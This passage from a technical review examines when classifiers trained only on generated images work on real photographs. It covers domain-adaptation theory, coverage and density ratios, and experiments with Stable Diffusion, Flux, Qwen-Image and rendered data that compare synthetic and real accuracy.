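Any two classifiers that the developer might end up with disagree on some share of synthetic images and some share of real ones. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between those two shares for any such pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of synthetic and real error that any single classifier of this type can reach. If λ is large, no classifier of this type does well on both populations, and training on one is a poor way to prepare for the other.

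The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. On photographs, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than it is on synthetic images. On synthetic images, the two disagree only when at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if the synthetic error is 2%, ½d is 10% and λ is 3%, the real error is at most 15%.

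Developers can estimate the divergence without any labels by training a separator, the same kind of real-versus-synthetic classifier that detects a distribution shift. Ben-David and colleagues show that ½d is at least 2a − 1, where a is the separator's accuracy on equal numbers of real and synthetic images. This holds if the separator is of the same type as the classifiers under study and that type includes one that gives every image the same label. A separator that does no better than chance (a = 0.5) adds nothing to the bound. One with 75% accuracy adds 50 points, and one with 99% adds 98, which leaves the bound almost uninformative. Estimating λ is also difficult because it requires labelled photographs, which the developer had hoped to avoid.

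*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a shared labelling rule cannot replace either of these terms. Without labelled examples from P, no training algorithm can guarantee success from a shared rule and a small divergence alone, or from a shared rule and a small λ alone. One of the paper's examples uses points on a line. Real points lie at 0, 2ξ, 4ξ and so on, all with label 1, and synthetic points lie at ξ, 3ξ, 5ξ and so on, all with label 0. The available classifiers give label 1 to everything below some cut-off and 0 to everything above it. No point belongs to both groups, so one labelling rule fits both, and the divergence shrinks with the spacing ξ. But a learner trained only on the synthetic points will answer 0 everywhere and get nearly every real point wrong. Labels of natural images do not alternate like this. The example shows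 only that assuming a shared rule guarantees very little, because the assumption does not constrain the labels of images the generator never produces.

### When the generator covers all real images

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) focus mainly on coverage in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*. They assume a shared labelling rule and distinguish three cases, in which Q covers all, part or none of P.

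The synthetic distribution Q covers the real distribution P if every set of images with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. The generator can then produce every kind of image found in P, though it may produce some too rarely. The density ratio measures this shortfall. An image with a ratio of 5 is five times as likely under P as under Q.

If the ratio never exceeds some number C, the bound on the excess error after training on synthetic images is at most √C times the bound for training on photographs, or about 2.2 times for a ratio of 5. Apart from this factor, both bounds have the form √(ε + r), where ε reflects how well the chosen type of network can fit the labelling rule, and r shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of training images n grows.

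The guarantee is weaker if the ratio has no ceiling and only its average size is limited. For example, if the average of the squared ratio under Q is finite, the square root becomes a fourth root. Leaving ε aside, halving the bound then takes 256 times as many images, compared with 16 times when the ratio has a ceiling.

Odunlami and colleagues tested the first case on points in a plane. The real points lay on a ring, and the synthetic points filled a disk that contained it. They trained 100 small networks on each kind of data and tested all of them on real points. The two groups improved at similar rates, but with small training sets the results of synthetic training varied much more, because the number of synthetic points that fell on the ring depended on chance. The researchers recommend using far more synthetic images than the number of photographs one would otherwise use.

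Nobody can confirm that an actual generator belongs to this case. GANs turn a short list of random numbers into an image, so their output probably covers a smaller part of the space of possible images than photographs do. Diffusion models may give every possible image some positive probability, which would satisfy the definition of coverage but help little if the ratio were enormous. With a synthetic error of 2%, a ratio of 50 already allows a real error of 100%. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If these numbers were independent under both P and Q, and the two distributions differed by a factor of up to 1.001 on each number, the ratio could reach about 10⁶⁵. Pixels are not independent, so this figure does not estimate the ratio for any generator, but it shows how small differences can accumulate.

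### When it covers only some of them, or none

Suppose a classifier has a synthetic error of 2%. Suppose also that the generator misses 15% of real images entirely, and that the remaining 85% are never more than five times as dense under P as under Q. The images that the classifier gets wrong make up 2% of Q, so they can make up at most 5 × 2% = 10% of P. The synthetic test contains no information about the other 15%, and the classifier could be wrong on all of them. This gives

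err_P(h) ≤ 5 × 2% + 15% = 25%.

A synthetic accuracy of 98% therefore guarantees only 75% accuracy on real images. Training on more synthetic images could reduce the 10%, but even a perfect synthetic score would leave the 15% from uncovered images. If the classifier mislabelled one in ten of those images, they would add only 1.5 points to the error, but checking this requires labelled photographs.

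The calculation is a special case of a bound that *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) proves for groups of classifiers that vote on the label. The bound has three terms. The first measures how often the voters disagree on images from P, the second multiplies a form of error on Q by a measure of the density ratio, and the third accounts for the part of P that Q misses. With only one voter, the first term is zero, and if the measure is the largest ratio, the other two terms are the ones in the example.

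Odunlami and colleagues prove that this pessimism about uncovered images is unavoidable. A classifier could give the best possible answer on every image the generator can produce and the worst possible answer on every image it cannot. If the chosen type of network is flexible enough to approximate this classifier, then some setting of its adjustable numbers has nearly the lowest possible synthetic error and nearly the highest possible error on the uncovered images. Even an infinite supply of synthetic images would not help, because the bad classifier differs from a good one only on images the generator never produces. More flexible networks can approximate the bad classifier more closely, so the worst case gets worse as flexibility increases.

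In the third case, Q covers none of P, so the same construction applies to every photograph. If the labels are never ambiguous, some classifier has almost no error on synthetic images but an error of almost 100% on real ones. The theorem does not prove that training will find this classifier.

### Close distributions and smooth classifiers

Making synthetic images extremely similar to real ones does not by itself restore the guarantee. A common measure of this similarity is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which the images of one distribution must be moved to turn it into the other. It can be tiny even when the distributions share no images. For example, suppose the brightness value of the top-left pixel is odd in every photograph, and a generator copies photographs perfectly except that it makes this value even. The images look identical and the Wasserstein distance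 is almost zero, but a classifier that uses this pixel could label every synthetic image correctly and every photograph wrongly.

Such a classifier has to change its answer abruptly between two nearly identical images. A Lipschitz condition rules this out by limiting how fast the output can change as the image changes. Say a network computes a score f(x) and chooses label 1 when the score is positive. If the score can change by at most L for each unit of distance between images, the label cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/L. Odunlami and colleagues place the same kind of limit, L*, on the true labelling rule, with f*(x) as the logarithm of the odds that x has label 1. Each synthetic image that the classifier labels correctly then has a safe radius

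r(x) = min( |f(x)|/L, |f*(x)|/L* ),

within which neither the classifier's answer nor the correct answer can change. With a score of 3 and a limit of 1.5, the classifier's answer holds for 2 units. If the true log-odds are 2 and their limit is also 2, the correct answer holds for 1 unit, so the safe radius is 1.

The excess real error is at most the share of photographs outside all of these safe regions, even if the generator never reproduces any photograph exactly. A related theorem adds L′ × (Wasserstein distance) to the terms under the square root in the earlier guarantee, where L′ combines the limits on the network and the labelling rule. Closeness helps here because the classifier can no longer exploit tiny differences.

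A network whose output can change only slowly as the image changes may be unable to fit the labelling rule. The condition is also hard to apply to photographs. Small, deliberately chosen pixel changes can alter the label an ordinary network assigns, so the safe radius of such a network may be tiny, and nobody knows L* for a category such as "brown bear". The theorem shows what kind of restriction would make synthetic training safe, but it does not certify any existing classifier.

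### Big cats and bears from four generators

To see which case is realistic, Odunlami and colleagues took eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears, with 1,300 photographs each. A vision-language model described each of the 10,400 photographs, and four recent generators used the descriptions as prompts. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the full set. HunyuanImage 3.0 needed so much compute that it made only 1,000 images, for a total of 32,200. Since every synthetic image had a real counterpart with roughly the same content, differences in subject matter should have had little effect on the results.

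The researchers first trained a separator on top of V-JEPA, a network whose own training data did not include ImageNet. The separator distinguished real from synthetic images almost perfectly for every generator, although many of the synthetic images look like photographs to people. A perfect separator exists exactly when two distributions do not overlap. Near-perfect separation is therefore evidence that the generators miss much of P, but not proof, since a separator can reach 99% accuracy when the distributions overlap a little. Even so, the result means that the bound of Ben-David and colleagues guarantees almost nothing about networks that can separate the images this well.

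In the second experiment, the researchers tried to build the bad classifier from the theorem by training networks on correctly labelled synthetic images and on photographs whose labels they had inverted. The networks' error was up to 0.5% on synthetic images and reached 99.25% on real ones, so a developer who looked only at the synthetic score would have thought them excellent.

This proves that such classifiers exist, but does not show how likely anyone is to end up with one. The networks learned to fail on photographs because the researchers deliberately trained them on mislabelled photographs, which a developer of an ordinary synthetic training set would not have. Odunlami and colleagues write that these models would almost certainly never arise in normal training. They take the result as further evidence that real and synthetic images barely overlap, since with full coverage the correct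 and inverted labels would eventually contradict each other. But this evidence is not independent of the first experiment, because anyone with a good separator and a good classifier can combine them into a bad classifier by reversing the classifier's answer whenever the separator detects a photograph. If each is right on 99% of photographs, the combination is wrong on at least 98%.

To test the typical case, 90 networks from 14 families, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and much simpler designs, were trained on synthetic images alone. Networks with lower error on synthetic images also tended to have lower error on real ones. The relation was close to a straight line for each generator, with the highest r², 0.92, for Qwen-Image.

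### Why ordinary training avoids the worst case

Nearly complete separation and a correlation this strong seem hard to reconcile, and Odunlami and colleagues conclude that the data alone cannot explain both. They credit inductive biases, the tendencies of a network design and training procedure to produce some rules rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Why these tendencies are so favourable remains an open problem. Ordinary training on synthetic images does not reward a network for detecting photographs and treating them differently, because the training set contains none.

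Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, offer a partial explanation of why accuracies on two sets of photographs fall near a line, and it may extend to synthetic images. One of its two conditions is that a stronger model correctly classifies nearly every picture that a weaker one does. They checked this for 66 ImageNet models. In every pair, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9% of the pictures, and in about three-quarters of the pairs this happened on fewer than 5%.

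The other condition is that the shift does not change too much how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs among any three models. One such combination is the first model being right while the other two are wrong. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the frequencies of these combinations changed by factors of roughly 0.7 to 1.4, plus or minus less than one percentage point. Mania and Sra give an example of three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. If the models made their errors independently, a shift of this size could leave the middle one 16 points off the line through the other two. If each stronger model got right everything the weaker ones did, the middle one could be at most 5.5 points off.

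The second condition concerns only which models are right on an image, so two populations can satisfy it even when a separator can tell them apart perfectly. The separation test would then be compatible with the correlation among the 90 networks. The classifier trained on inverted labels breaks the condition because it is almost never wrong on a synthetic image that ordinary classifiers get right, but nearly always wrong on a photograph that they get right. But Mania and Sra tested their conditions on photographs, and somebody would have to check them on synthetic images before relying on this account.

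### What the correlation leaves open

A correlation can be strong even when real error is high, because r² measures how closely the points follow a line, not where the line lies. The relation also held within each generator's images, but comparisons between generators can look quite different. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* reports tests of one network design, ResNet-50, trained separately on images from each of 13 generators. Each network was tested on synthetic images from its own generator and on real photographs.

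| Training images | Synthetic accuracy (%) | Real accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.6 | 45.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 92.6 | 39.4 |
| Flux-dev | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| Qwen | 97.9 | 9.9 |
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0 |

Across all 13 generators, the correlation between accuracy on synthetic images and accuracy on real ones is about −0.45. The network with 97.9% synthetic accuracy labelled nine out of ten photographs wrongly. The paper's explanation is that classes are easier to tell apart in synthetic images than in real ones. A generator that draws every class in a single recognisable way makes the synthetic test easy and leaves much of P uncovered. On this evidence, a synthetic score may help a developer choose between network designs trained on the same generator's images, but it is a poor way to choose the generator.

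An overall correlation can also hide groups of images on which it reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for such groups. They found some, occasionally more than half of a test set, in which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Because they searched for reversals deliberately, their results don't show how often a developer would encounter one. But an r² of 0.92 over all the photographs of bears and big cats doesn't rule out a reversal for a smaller group, such as bears in snow.

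### When the generator draws the wrong thing

All three cases of Odunlami and colleagues assume a shared labelling rule. In practice, a synthetic image's label usually comes from its prompt. *Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images* (2025) treats such labels as inherently accurate and uses generated images to correct wrong labels on other training data. This is reasonable when the prompt has one clear meaning, but many class names are ambiguous.

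*Fake it till you make it* (2022) reports that Stable Diffusion, prompted with ImageNet's class names, generated the wrong object for "wing" and for "papillon", a dog breed named after the French word for butterfly. Some of its images for "green mamba" showed a car of that name instead of the snake, and some for "walking stick" showed canes instead of the insect. Adding a broader category to the prompt could create new errors. For example, adding "toy dog" to the prompt for "shih-tzu" produced many dog-shaped toys. For *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023), researchers looked for such problems by running a classifier on 50 generated images per class, and changed the prompts for 105 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

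An earlier and simpler theorem by Ben-David and colleagues allows the labelling rules to differ and adds a term for how often they do. In the worked example, suppose people would reject the labels of 3% of the synthetic images. A classifier that agrees with the prompts on 98% of the synthetic images could then be wrong, by people's standards, on up to 5% of them. The bound rises from 25% to 40% (5 × 5% + 15%).

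For a single class, lost coverage can do more harm than wrong labels. If every "papillon" prompt produced butterflies, only one in 1,000 images would be mislabelled, assuming 1,000 classes of equal size. But the training set would contain no papillon dogs labelled as such, so the classifier would not learn to label them correctly. A synthetic test made from the same prompts would not reveal the problem, because "papillon" would count as the correct label for its butterfly images.

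Wrong labels can also weaken or reverse the correlation between synthetic and real error. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut to the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had memorised every wrong label, those with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on shifted data. Among networks that had not memorised them all, the relation was weaker but still positive. In a second experiment, with coloured digits, the relation reversed only at high rates of label noise, so a few wrong labels are unlikely to have this effect. However, in a simplified mathematical model with some label noise, adding training data raised ordinary accuracy and lowered accuracy on shifted data. This is a reason for caution about using more images to make up for a generator's weaknesses, at least until someone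 has checked the labels.

Better prompts can prevent many of these errors. The captions that Odunlami and colleagues used describe particular photographs, so they avoid much of the ambiguity of a bare class name. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) describes a more direct remedy, which is to give the generator a randomly chosen training photograph of the class along with the class name. This reduced both wrong objects and images in the wrong visual style, but it also made the images less varied, so a developer who uses it may gain accurate labels but lose coverage.

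## Classifiers trained only on synthetic images and tested on photographs

Nobody can verify the conditions of these theorems for an actual generator, so a developer who wants to know a classifier's real accuracy has to measure it on photographs. The researcher first chooses the classes, usually some or all of ImageNet's 1,000, and makes labelled images of each by prompting a generator or rendering 3D models, often as many as there are photographs to replace. The researcher then trains a network from scratch on these images alone, starting its adjustable numbers at random values. The researcher also trains the same kind of network on photographs, with the same procedure, and tests both networks on the same held-out photographs. The difference between their accuracies is called the synthetic-to-real gap.

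Testing on photographs is the most direct test available of whether training only on synthetic images can teach a classifier to recognise real objects. The photographs include kinds of images that the generator never imitates, which a synthetic test set would leave out. A network of the same design trained on photographs provides a baseline, because hard classes and a weak design lower its accuracy too.

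The gap can overstate the difference in recognition, though, because a network trained on ImageNet's photographs also learns what is typical of that collection. *Diversity and Diffusion* gives the example of the class "whiskey jug", which ImageNet illustrates with clay jars that have distinctive labels. Stable Diffusion also generates other kinds of whiskey jug, so a network trained on its images may score lower on ImageNet because it has learned a broader meaning of the term.

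### The classification accuracy score

In 2019, Suman Ravuri and Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind used this experiment to evaluate large generators, including some that were not GANs. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, they replaced every training image in ImageNet with a generated one of the same class and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. They called the network's accuracy on the real validation images the generator's classification accuracy score. They reasoned that if a generator had captured the distribution of real images, its output would be as good for training as the photographs.

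A classifier trained on photographs reached 73.1% accuracy when tested on other photographs. A classifier trained on images from BigGAN-deep, one of the best GANs of the time, reached 42.7%, even though many of those images looked nearly photographic. It had zero accuracy on balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas. On six classes, including red foxes and strawberries, it was slightly more accurate than the classifier trained on photographs.

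Until then, researchers had mostly graded GANs with two measures of image quality, both based on a network trained on ImageNet. The Inception Score is high when that network labels each generated image confidently and the labels are spread over many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the network's internal features for real images (x) and generated ones (y), using their means μ and covariances Σ:

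FID = ‖μₓ − μᵧ‖² + tr(Σₓ + Σᵧ − 2(ΣₓΣᵧ)^½).

A lower FID is better. To compare these measures with classifiers' accuracy on photographs, Ravuri and Vinyals varied a setting called truncation, which limits how extreme BigGAN's random inputs can be. Low truncation gives cleaner images with less variety. They also tested VQ-VAE-2, a different type of generator that first learns to compress and restore images.

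| Training images | Inception Score | FID | Real accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 339 | 20.8 | 5.1 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.5 | 316 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 215 | 7.4 | 39.1 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 109 | 11.8 | 42.7 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 43 | 38.1 | 54.8 |
| Photographs compressed and restored by VQ-VAE-2 | 204 | 8.7 | 69.9 |
| Photographs | 332 | 2.5 | 73.1 |

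With truncation at 0.2, BigGAN's images had a better Inception Score than real photographs, but a classifier trained on them mislabelled 95% of photographs. Across the truncation settings, the correlation between Inception Score and accuracy on photographs was −0.86. The Inception Score is not lowered when a generator draws each class in only one way. FID accounts for variety, but its correlation with accuracy on photographs was only 0.16. FID was also better for BigGAN's images at truncation 1.0 than for the restored photographs, which look almost identical to the originals and are far better for training.

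Ravuri and Vinyals concede that a high classification accuracy score does not prove that a generator is good. A generator that had memorised its training photographs would score as well as the photographs themselves. This is a problem when grading generators, but it matters less when measuring how often the resulting classifier is right, provided the generator had not memorised the test photographs.

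### Copies of ImageNet made with Stable Diffusion

BigGAN-deep and VQ-VAE-2 had been trained on ImageNet's own photographs, but text-to-image generators made it possible to create a synthetic training set from the class names alone. In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make "ImageNet clones", synthetic datasets with the same classes and number of images per class as the originals. They ran most of their experiments on ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 classes with 126,689 training images.

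When tested on photographs, a ResNet-50 trained on photographs reached 87.4% accuracy, while one trained on images generated from bare class names reached 43.1%. Prompts that added a broader category and a variety of scenes raised this to 51.5%. The guidance scale, which controls how closely the generator follows the prompt, had a much larger effect. Lower guidance gives images that are more varied but less polished and sometimes incoherent. Reducing it from the default of 7.5 to 2.0 raised accuracy from 43.1% to 63.5% with bare class names, and adding a dictionary definition to each name brought it to 64.8%.

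Across all 1,000 classes, a network trained on the best synthetic clone of ImageNet scored 42.9%, while one trained on ImageNet's photographs scored 76.1%. Some of this 33-point gap arose because the second network's training photographs came from the same collection as the test images. On ImageNetV2, a separately collected set of test photographs, the network trained on photographs fell to 71.1% and the one trained on the clone stayed at 43.0%, narrowing the gap to about 28 points.

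The clones did relatively well on sketches and artistic renditions. The 100-class clone, trained on 50 times as many images as the network trained on photographs, scored slightly higher than that network on both kinds of image. It had probably seen more drawings, because Stable Diffusion had learned from web images of many kinds and some prompts, such as "pirate ship", tended to produce illustrations. The clone for the full 1,000 classes trailed by 7.5 points on sketches and 9.9 on renditions, but it was trained on only as many images as the network it was compared with.

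Hennicke and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real*, looked for the part of the network responsible for the gap of roughly 23 points on ImageNet-100. They divided a ResNet-50 into 18 successive layers, took the early layers from a network trained on photographs, froze them, and trained the rest on synthetic images. Taking up to 14 layers this way raised accuracy by at most 2 points, and taking layers 15 to 17 as well added another 18.4. In the reverse experiment, they froze early layers trained on synthetic images and trained the rest on photographs. Freezing 16 layers lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points, but freezing the 17th as well lowered it by a further 11.3.

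Early layers of such networks respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to more abstract combinations. Training on synthetic images therefore seems to teach most of the general visual features that photographs do, but not how to combine them into ImageNet's classes. Another result from Sariyildiz and colleagues fits this. They kept their trained networks as feature extractors and fitted only a simple final classifier to photographs from ten other datasets. Features learned from the synthetic copy of ImageNet gave an average accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.7% for a standard network trained on the photographs. A classifier with low accuracy on photographs can therefore still have learned a good deal about real images. The low accuracy still describes how the whole classifier performs when used without retraining, because its last layers are poor.

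Hennicke and colleagues also tested other explanations, including differences in colour statistics and image augmentation (random cropping and similar changes during training). Some had an effect, but none closed the gap.

### Whether more images close the gap

A developer can generate as many images as their budget allows. On ImageNet-100, using ten times as many images raised the clone's accuracy from 64.8% to 72.4%, but using fifty times as many raised it only to 73.3%.

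Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, studied this more systematically with Stable Diffusion and two Google generators, Imagen and Muse. They made 54 synthetic versions of ImageNet with different prompts and guidance settings, each with 1.3 million images, and then trained on up to 4 million images and more from selected configurations. Their main measure was the loss on real validation pictures, a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. Up to about 4 million images, the loss L fell with the number of training images D roughly as

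L ∝ D^(−k).

The exponent k measures how quickly the loss falls as the dataset grows. Doubling the dataset cuts the loss by about 13% when k = 0.2 and by about 7% when k = 0.1. Default prompts and guidance gave a very small k. Tuning them raised k considerably, but even with the best synthetic configuration, the loss fell more slowly than with photographs. The difference was smaller when the classifiers were tested on sketches and renditions, where training on enough synthetic images could overtake training on ImageNet's photographs.

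The 54 versions differed in recognisability, meaning how well a classifier trained on photographs identifies the generated images, and in diversity, the spread of the images within each class. Accuracy on photographs was poor whenever either was too low. Within a single configuration, however, extra data most improved the classes that the generator drew most recognisably, and a class's diversity made almost no difference to how much it improved. For some classes the generator could not draw the right thing, and more images hardly helped. Fan and colleagues consider such classes the main reason synthetic images are less effective than photographs for training. If that were the whole explanation, newer generators that follow prompts more accurately should narrow the gap.

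### Newer generators and lower real accuracy

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues found the opposite in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (February 2026) when they prompted generators with class names. They used 13 open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 to make 100,000 images each, 500 for each of 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set for 80 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on the 10,000 ImageNet validation pictures of those classes. The table adds the other nine generators to the four discussed earlier, and its last column gives the difference from the 73.0% accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on 100,000 photographs.

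| Generator | Year | Synthetic accuracy (%) | Real accuracy (%) | Synthetic-to-real gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 79.6 | 45.5 | 27.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 51.6 | 30.5 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 83.2 | 30.5 | 42.5 |
| SDXL Turbo | 2023 | 99.2 | 10.3 | 62.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 92.6 | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 94.6 | 38.9 | 34.1 |
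| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 77.6 | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 97.6 | 15.0 | 58.0 |
| Sana | 2024 | 97.3 | 22.1 | 50.9 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 95.5 | 19.3 | 53.7 |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 94.4 | 16.1 | 56.9 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 93.3 | 24.7 | 48.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 97.9 | 9.9 | 63.1 |

A developer who trained a classifier on images from Qwen-Image and had no labelled photographs to test on would see only its 97.9% accuracy on synthetic images. That score is a correct estimate of the classifier's accuracy on more images from Qwen-Image. It implies about 210 errors in 10,000 images, but the classifier made about 9,010 errors on the 10,000 photographs. This is better than guessing, which would get about 50 photographs right, but it is useless for almost any practical purpose. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the margin is only about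 0.6 points either way, and the high synthetic score rules out a failure in training.

In the full table, too, synthetic accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a generator. The two generators with the highest synthetic accuracy, SDXL Turbo and Qwen-Image, have the lowest real accuracy. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which gives the best real accuracy, comes eleventh out of 13 on synthetic accuracy.

Accuracy on photographs declines less regularly over time than the contrast between the oldest and newest generators suggests. Three of the generators (the two Turbo models and Flux-schnell) are fast versions that make an image in four steps instead of 50, and classifiers trained on their images all do badly. Without these three, average accuracy on photographs is 45.5% for generators from 2022, 30.5% for 2023, 29.6% for 2024 and 17.3% for 2025, but the 2022 average comes from only one model and the 2025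 average from two. The figures leave little doubt that newer generators did not bring the improvement one might expect, but they are weak evidence for a steady decline.

### Fine detail, density and coverage

To find out what the synthetic images lacked, Adamkiewicz and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. They converted images to depth maps, which record only the estimated distance of each point from the camera and so keep overall structure but not colour or texture. They also trained a network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so has no information about overall structure. The gap was much narrower on depth maps than on patches. It was also narrower on images filtered to keep only broad variations in brightness and colour than on images filtered to keep only fine detail. Synthetic images thus seem to reproduce the layout of objects better than their surfaces.

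Most of these models work on a compressed form of the image and expand it at the end, which causes some of the damage to fine detail. When the researchers passed ordinary photographs through the compression step of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained on the results, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%. With fine detail alone, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. Flux's compression step gave almost the same figures, 70.6% and 37.7%, so this step cannot explain why Flux-dev's images are so much worse for training than those of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

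Lost variety is a better candidate. The researchers measured it with two quantities, density and coverage, which they calculated on image features from CLIP. Each photograph gets a neighbourhood that extends as far as its k-th nearest fellow photograph. Then

coverage = share of photographs with at least one synthetic image in their neighbourhood,

density = (1/k) × average number of neighbourhoods that a synthetic image falls in.

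Suppose there are 100 photographs of dogs, and every synthetic dog closely resembles the same ten. Coverage is then only about 10%, but density can be high, because all the synthetic images lie where photographs are crowded together. If both are low, many of the synthetic images are unlike any photograph. (Learning theory defines coverage by what a generator could ever produce, whereas this measure depends on a finite sample and on the features chosen.)

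Accuracy on real photographs rose with coverage and fell with density. Many of the generators that did worst had high density, which suggests they kept producing a few typical versions of each class. Sample images from the newer models often show the object sharp and centred in front of a blurred or plain background. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 had low density as well as low coverage, so their images had shifted away from photographs. SDXL, for example, tends to produce artistic images when the prompt does not specify a style.

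Networks trained on photographs labelled the synthetic images fairly well, even when networks trained on those images did badly on photographs. *Diversity and Diffusion* reports figures for this asymmetry across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a larger ResNet.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy at guidance 7.5 (%) | Accuracy at guidance 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
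| Synthetic | Photographs | 26.3 | 43.4 |
| Photographs | Synthetic | 72.2 | 59.2 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 98.8 | 91.0 |

The same ResNet trained and tested on photographs scored 80.8%. Lowering the guidance made the synthetic images more varied, which raised accuracy on photographs by 17 points and lowered both accuracies on synthetic images. Typical synthetic images can be easy to classify. The more recent dataset *GenSyn10* (2026) contains 60,000 small images from three generators in the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 labelled up to 96.86% of the GenSyn10 images correctly.

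One would expect this asymmetry if the synthetic images covered only a narrow, typical part of the distribution of real photographs. A training set of varied photographs would then include pictures similar to the synthetic ones, but a synthetic training set would include nothing like the less typical photographs.

### Short prompts and a single guidance setting

Adamkiewicz and colleagues also made images from detailed prompts, which combined the class name with a two- or three-sentence caption of a training photograph written by a language model. The captions raised coverage, lowered density and improved accuracy on real photographs, most of all for newer generators that had done poorly with class names alone. They did little for texture and fine detail. The newer generators that had benefited most from captions did worse with 100 captions per class, each used for five images, than with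 a separate caption for every image.

The reported decline therefore applies to short prompts. A generator trained to follow instructions closely tends to vary little between images when the prompt is only "goldfish". Earlier generators filled in the background and pose less predictably, so they were less useful to illustrators but produced better training data. Captions restore some of the variety, but these captions described the photographs that the synthetic images were supposed to replace. The researchers call this a best case and point out that a developer with no photographs could not write such captions.

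Guidance is a more serious concern for the comparison between generators, because all 13 used a setting of 2.0 and the best setting differs between generators. Fan and colleagues recommend 1.5 to 10 for Stable Diffusion, but no more than 2 for Imagen and Muse. A setting of 2.0 had worked well for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the ImageNet clones, and its close relative, Stable Diffusion 1.5, ranked first here. Tuning each generator separately might change the order considerably. It seems less likely to remove the whole difference, since Stable Diffusion gained 17 to 20 points from a large change in guidance, while Qwen-Image is almost 36 points behind Stable Diffusion 1.5.

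The study is also limited to open models, so it provides no evidence about large companies' closed generators. It uses a fifth of ImageNet's classes and fewer than half as many pictures per class, and the researchers acknowledge that the trend might differ with larger training sets. They found a similar order among five of the generators when they trained networks to locate objects and to outline them, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 first and Qwen-Image last in both tasks. But those experiments reused the same images, so they would share any effect of a poorly chosen guidance setting.

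### Rendered images and domain randomisation

A developer using a renderer can add variety through domain randomisation, without captions or a guidance setting. This means choosing each scene's properties at random, including lighting, camera position, background and surface materials. The aim is to vary the scenes so widely that the network processes real photographs as one more variation. The images need not be realistic, and many are deliberately absurd.

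In *Domain randomization for neural network classification*, Valtchev and Wu (2021) used the game engine Unity to render 10,000 images of cats and 10,000 of dogs from ten 3D cat models and 28 dog models. They gave each animal a random pose and random lighting, partly hid it behind other objects, and used surface textures ranging from rock to cake sprinkles. A classifier trained on these images labelled 86% to 88% of test photographs correctly, compared with about 97.5% for one trained on the same number of photographs. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%.

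They then removed one source of variation at a time. Using only one model of a cat and one of a dog lowered accuracy by almost 16 points. Fixing the sky or the surrounding textures made little difference. Accuracy rose by nearly 3 points when nothing blocked the view and the animals stood in their default upright pose, possibly because the test photographs mostly show pets clearly and standing still. Some kinds of variety evidently help more than others, and the best choice depends on the photographs the classifier will have to label. The rendered images also did not prepare the classifier for every new style, since it scored almost 20 points lower on cartoon cats and dogs than the one trained on photographs.

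Both classifiers in this experiment used VGG-16, a pre-trained network whose standard version was trained on ImageNet, which includes many photographs of dogs. Only the last part of each network was trained on the new images. The result shows that training on renderings can get a network with good visual features to separate two classes, but it is much weaker evidence that a network could learn those features from renderings.

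*Hybrid synthetic data generation pipeline that outperforms real data* (Natarajan and Madden, 2023) describes training images made by placing free 3D models of mugs, chairs and other objects on top of nine photographs in a virtual world, then rendering them at many rotations and from several viewpoints. A ResNet-152 pre-trained on ImageNet photographs and then trained further on these images correctly labelled 72% of the pictures in ten ObjectNet classes. It scored lower when the further training used photographs from Google Images instead. The renderings included unusual angles like those in ObjectNet, which web photographs mostly lack. Choosing among ten classes is much easier than choosing among ObjectNet's usual 113, so the 72% is not comparable with published results for the whole set.

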